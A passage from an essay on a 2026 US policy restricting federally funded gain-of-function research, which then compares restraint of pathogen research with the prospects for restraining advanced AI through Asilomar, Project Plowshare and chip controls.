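The serious consequences could include a surge of patients that disrupts hospitals, or large losses in agricultural trade. A footnote also prohibits creating mirror organisms. People who warned against mirror life in 2024 had asked funders for roughly this ban, and the largest public funder of biomedical research has now adopted it.

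*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) contrasts this approach with earlier rules, which relied on a limited list of pathogens. The new definition can apply to any microbe or toxin that causes harm. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the change because no list could include everything that biologists might do. He is right about lists, but a researcher can check one in a minute, while two experts may never agree on what makes a risk "substantial".

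The policy also forbids funding any life sciences research in "countries of concern", however harmless the experiment. This ban has more to do with rivalry and trust between governments than with the danger of particular viruses.

### Who reviews borderline work

The policy classifies an experiment as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if it could produce one of the seven outcomes but the risk of that is not substantial. An agency can fund such an experiment after a review.

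The lead scientist first states in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is still interested, the scientist and committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it can't become the forbidden kind. A single national board then has about 90 days to make a recommendation. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose lead scientists declared that there was nothing to review.

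If approved work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop and tell the funder within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, adds that a false declaration could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

The board is more independent of the scientists than of the government, although its official title includes the words "independent third-party". The funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it with outside experts.

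In 2017 reviewers could approve a dangerous experiment if they thought the benefits were large enough. The new board is instead supposed to confirm that an experiment isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. But according to another footnote, the value of new vaccines and drugs should be weighed against the possible harm. Department heads can also request a review within 30 days during an emergency, or for national security, if the potential benefits exceed the risks. A board that read these passages generously could approve much of the research that the main text seems to forbid.

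Agencies therefore need to explain how they will apply the definition. The policy gives them 120 days from 20 July, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance, although another passage allows 180 days. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period and keeps suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the board exist. No agency seems to have published its guidance yet. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed new laboratory safety rules in August, but those are separate from this guidance.

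### Private money

The new policy doesn't prohibit a company from paying for its own gain-of-function experiments. According to the first footnote of the U.S. Government document, stopping all such research would take an act of Congress. The document leaves private funding to a working group. A university that accepts federal money must look for dangerous experiments on its premises, whoever funds them, and report them every year. The government "strongly" encourages it to stop them. An institution without federal money has no such duty, but ignoring the rules may make it harder to get a grant later.

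The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* mentions three bills in discussing independent review or a ban, but the ban it describes would also apply only to federally funded work. Screening of orders for custom-made DNA has the same gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the executive branch has designed a workable system for screening orders from federally funded scientists, and that Congress would have to extend it to other customers.

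The gap may matter little for now. A flu virus that spreads better between ferrets isn't a product, so few companies have a reason to make one. But a foundation, a rich individual or another government could pay for the work.

### The objection from microbiologists

The ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, objects that the policy's broad definitions could shut down research needed for responding to outbreaks. Some ordinary research does produce outcomes listed in the definition. Drug companies grow viruses in the presence of a new antiviral drug to see how the viruses become resistant, and the Food and Drug Administration expects to see such studies. Making an agent resist a treatment is one of the seven listed outcomes. Adapting a coronavirus to mice produces another, because it changes which hosts the virus can infect.

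The policy forbids either experiment only if it could also cause serious harm to society, and a scientist could often show that it wouldn't. For example, a virus adapted to mice may well be weaker in people. But a university that misjudges this could lose its funding for years, so its lawyers may prefer to drop useful experiments that the policy allows. The ASM's objection is strongest on this point. Its warning about the effects of the government shutting down whole categories of research is harder to assess, since much will depend on the board and the guidance.

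The official summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, promises "a single, clear standard" and says the policy is not intended to impede basic research. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules. Their complaint is harder to dismiss as self-interest because they do not object to making an exception of this research.

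Allen Segal of the ASM was less hostile to the policy than the organisation's statement might suggest. He told CIDRAP that it was a step towards making other countries meet American standards, but he objected to the restrictions within the United States.

### The administration's choices

The Trump administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 and has told the regulator to license reactors faster. In January 2025, the month he took office, Trump also revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety and told officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes AI as a race that the United States must win.

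Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the same plan warned that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens. Yet the July 2026 policy doesn't forbid scientists from designing new biological agents on computers, unless a country or institution of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when somebody proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group to monitor developments in AI for biology.

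A design on a computer can't infect anyone, which is a sensible reason to treat the two stages differently. But critics of the ferret experiments worried about published instructions as well as escaped viruses, and a design is close to a set of instructions.

The administration therefore agrees with Buterin and others on making an exception for pathogens, but not for superintelligence. It also holds back technologies that most selective accelerationists would want to speed up. In January 2025 Trump stopped new leases for offshore wind farms, and in August the health department began winding down nearly $500 million of projects to develop mRNA vaccines.

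This record is hard to reconcile with a strict one-dial view, since the government sped up some technologies and held back others in the same two years. A weaker version of the view is still plausible, because suspicion of the scientists and officials who handled the pandemic may have contributed to both the ban on funding gain-of-function research and the retreat from mRNA vaccines. If so, hostility did spread from one technology to another, but only within medicine, not to reactors or AI.

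### If governments couldn't ban this, could they ban AI?

Some people who feared superintelligence saw the government's continued funding of gain-of-function research as a bad sign for their own cause. Many people hoped that a disaster caused by a weak AI would shock governments into stopping stronger ones. Nate Soares, who had advised people in early 2021 to work on pandemic policy as practice for AI, thought the pandemic had already tested that hope. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (October 2022), he argued that if the world couldn't agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that killed millions, it wouldn't agree to the much harder ban on AI research.

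He thought pathogens were the easier case because few researchers wanted to do the work and it had little commercial value. Enormous economic forces favour AI, and the argument that it will cause a catastrophe is more abstract. He said people had made a valiant effort on pandemics and achieved almost nothing.

The 2026 policy weakens this argument, because a government has now acted. To see by how much, suppose someone in 2022 gave a 20% chance that governments would ever really ban gain-of-function research and a 5% chance that they would ban dangerous AI. Suppose also that they would ban AI only if they could manage the easier ban. News of a complete ban on gain-of-function research would then raise the chance for AI to

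5% ÷ 20% = 25%.

But what happened was a restriction on funding in one country, which could easily happen even if a real ban never would. If the chance of such a restriction was 50% when no real ban was possible, and 100% when one was, the overall chance of seeing it was

20% + (80% × 50%) = 60%,

and the chance of a ban on dangerous AI rises only to 5% ÷ 60%, or about 8%. The starting numbers are invented. The comparison still shows why a mild restriction should change someone's mind much less than a ban would.

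There are other reasons not to expect too much. The policy arrived more than six years after Covid appeared. It depends on the executive branch, which has repeatedly replaced its rules on this research, so a future president could reverse it. The policy encourages other countries to stop but can't make them. AI companies, unlike most virologists, don't rely on public grants.

The evidence is mixed on Soares's point about how people respond to disasters. Covid clearly helped make the policy possible, even though scientists still disagree about whether a laboratory caused it. An AI disaster with an equally uncertain cause might also lead to restrictions after some years, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think there would be that much time.

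### The case for inevitability

In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (October 2025), Mechanize co-founders Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil make the more sweeping argument that governments can't choose which technologies will exist. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put obstacles in its way, but the shape of the land determines where the water goes.

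Their first piece of evidence is that different people have often invented the same thing at about the same time, sometimes without knowing of each other. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both submitted filings on the telephone to the US patent office on 14 February 1876. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had telephones. Civilisations that developed separately also came up with similar things. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found cities, roads, irrigation and a bureaucracy, although the people there had had no contact with Europe. On this account, inventors find technologies that the laws of nature and earlier inventions have made possible, and nobody has much control over the order in which they do so.

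The essay also argues that competition defeats attempts at restraint. Kings who tried to control the printing press failed, and so did Britain when it banned the export of industrial machinery. A country that refused to use AI would soon fall behind the others. The essay concludes that AI will eventually automate the whole economy, and that people may as well get the benefits sooner.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a single inventor can't prevent a technology by declining to work on it. It is much weaker evidence that laws can't, because nobody was trying to stop Bell and Gray from inventing the telephone. It also doesn't show when a technology will arrive. The Spanish found no iron tools or ships like their own in Mexico, so two civilisations can reach the same invention thousands of years apart. Selective accelerationists who want time to prepare for superintelligence need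 a delay of years or decades, and a technology can take a long time to arrive even if it is inevitable.

Nuclear weapons only partly support Mechanize's case. Several countries built them despite their horror. Governments haven't abolished them, given their enormous military value, but have limited how many countries got them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections and American promises to protect allies all seem to have contributed.

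### The record of restraint

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, collected examples of technologies that have been held back in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). Her list includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population), geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of people. She found the restraint on modifying people particularly striking because countries have held back without a formal agreement, even though enhanced citizens might make them more competitive. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

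Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, offers another reason why people underestimate restraint. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), he argues that people can see the technologies that were built but easily forget projects that were cancelled at the planning stage. A historian who looked only at existing machines would conclude that people never stop developing a technology.

Some of the record is discouraging for selective accelerationists. Grace also lists vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. By her account, the United States blocked human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s. Holding back these vaccines and nuclear power was a mistake, so her list supports the claim that societies can hold back a technology, but not the claim that they choose well which ones to hold back.

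Many entries also have another explanation. Some technologies were expensive, unpopular or not very useful, so giving them up took little restraint. How much we can learn about AI from the record depends on what people gave up in each case and why they stopped.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. When colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, Berg postponed the experiment.

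In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and about joining genes from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Scientists appear to have complied, though no law required it.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work needed sealed rooms or cabinets. They also wanted biologists to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, including some with highly dangerous pathogens, would have to wait. The pause on most of the work had lasted about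 seven months.

NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The biotechnology company Genentech produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982. Like the new policy on pathogens, the guidelines applied only to institutions that received federal money. Congress considered extending them to everyone but passed no law, and companies mostly followed them voluntarily. The guidelines are still in force, but NIH is now proposing to replace them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and remove red tape for low-risk work.

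This is close to what selective accelerationists want, because scientists stopped a few experiments, used the time to design safeguards, and then built an industry. Critics point out that the scientists judged their own work and gave the public little say. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later dismissed the fears as exaggerated. Since no disaster followed, we can't tell whether the precautions prevented one or were unnecessary.

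Asilomar also had advantages that a pause on AI would lack. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them relied on public grants, and nobody had yet made money from the technique. The scientists were asking one another only for a short delay. The pause lasted seven months among people who knew each other, which gives little reason to think that rival companies could wait ten years.

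### Digging with nuclear bombs

The US government abandoned Project Plowshare outright. The Atomic Energy Commission had started it in 1957 to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. Its engineers hoped to blast out harbours and canals and to break up rock that held natural gas.

They planned to begin with a harbour in Alaska, but local residents and biologists studying the area objected, and the commission shelved the plan in 1962. That year it exploded a bomb under the Nevada desert to test the method. The explosion dug a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep and sent radioactive dust across several states.

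Between 1967 and 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission used nuclear explosions in New Mexico and Colorado to try to release natural gas. The gas flowed, but it was slightly radioactive and could not realistically be sold to households. In 1974 Colorado voters required a public vote before any further nuclear explosion in the state. The government ended the programme in 1977.

The Soviet Union had a larger programme, with more than a hundred explosions, and continued it until 1988. The United States gave up the technology while its main rival was still using it. Soviet engineers used it to put out some burning gas wells, but the United States didn't suffer for having stopped.

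Someone at Mechanize could fairly reply that this technology was easy to give up. Excavators could dig canals without fallout, and gas companies later learned to fracture rock with pressurised water. Plowshare is a counterexample to the idea that governments will pursue every technology a rival pursues, but it doesn't show that they would give up one that offers a large advantage and has no substitute. Both sides usually describe advanced AI that way.

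Grace questions whether such an advantage would exist. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains something, but if the first superintelligence killed everyone, including its makers, there would be nothing to win. A government that understood this would have a selfish reason to stop. Her argument works only if governments believe in the danger, since a leader who puts the risk at 2% may still want to be first.

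### How AI differs from pathogen research

The two exceptions differ in ways that make AI harder to restrain in some respects and easier in others.

| | Making pathogens more dangerous | Building the most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Very little | Very large |
| Who pays | Mostly governments and foundations | Mostly companies and investors |
| Number of actors | 14 laboratories in 2017 for airborne bird flu, though many more have the skills | A small number of companies, though many more can adapt existing models |
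| Ease of detection | Hard, because the work fits in an ordinary-looking laboratory | Easier, as long as training needs huge data centres |

AI's commercial value is the greatest obstacle to holding it back. A virologist who loses a grant can study something else, and few voters will notice. A government that halted advanced AI would give up tax revenue and perhaps military strength, and it would anger investors, customers and employees, who can pay for far more lobbying than virologists can.

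AI looks easier to restrict when judged by the number of companies involved. Few can afford to train a leading model, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A few governments acting together could therefore restrict the hardware. Biology has no supply chain this concentrated, although the companies that make DNA to order come closest.

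A large data centre is also difficult to hide, since it needs as much electricity as a city and satellites can photograph it. A pathogen laboratory can look like any other laboratory, and the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme after promising not to have one. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what a data centre was doing than to locate it, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions.

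AI development may not stay comparatively easy to detect. If Buterin is right that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what now requires a supercomputer, controls on chips would work best early and then weaken, so governments would have to accept the economic loss while the danger was still in dispute.
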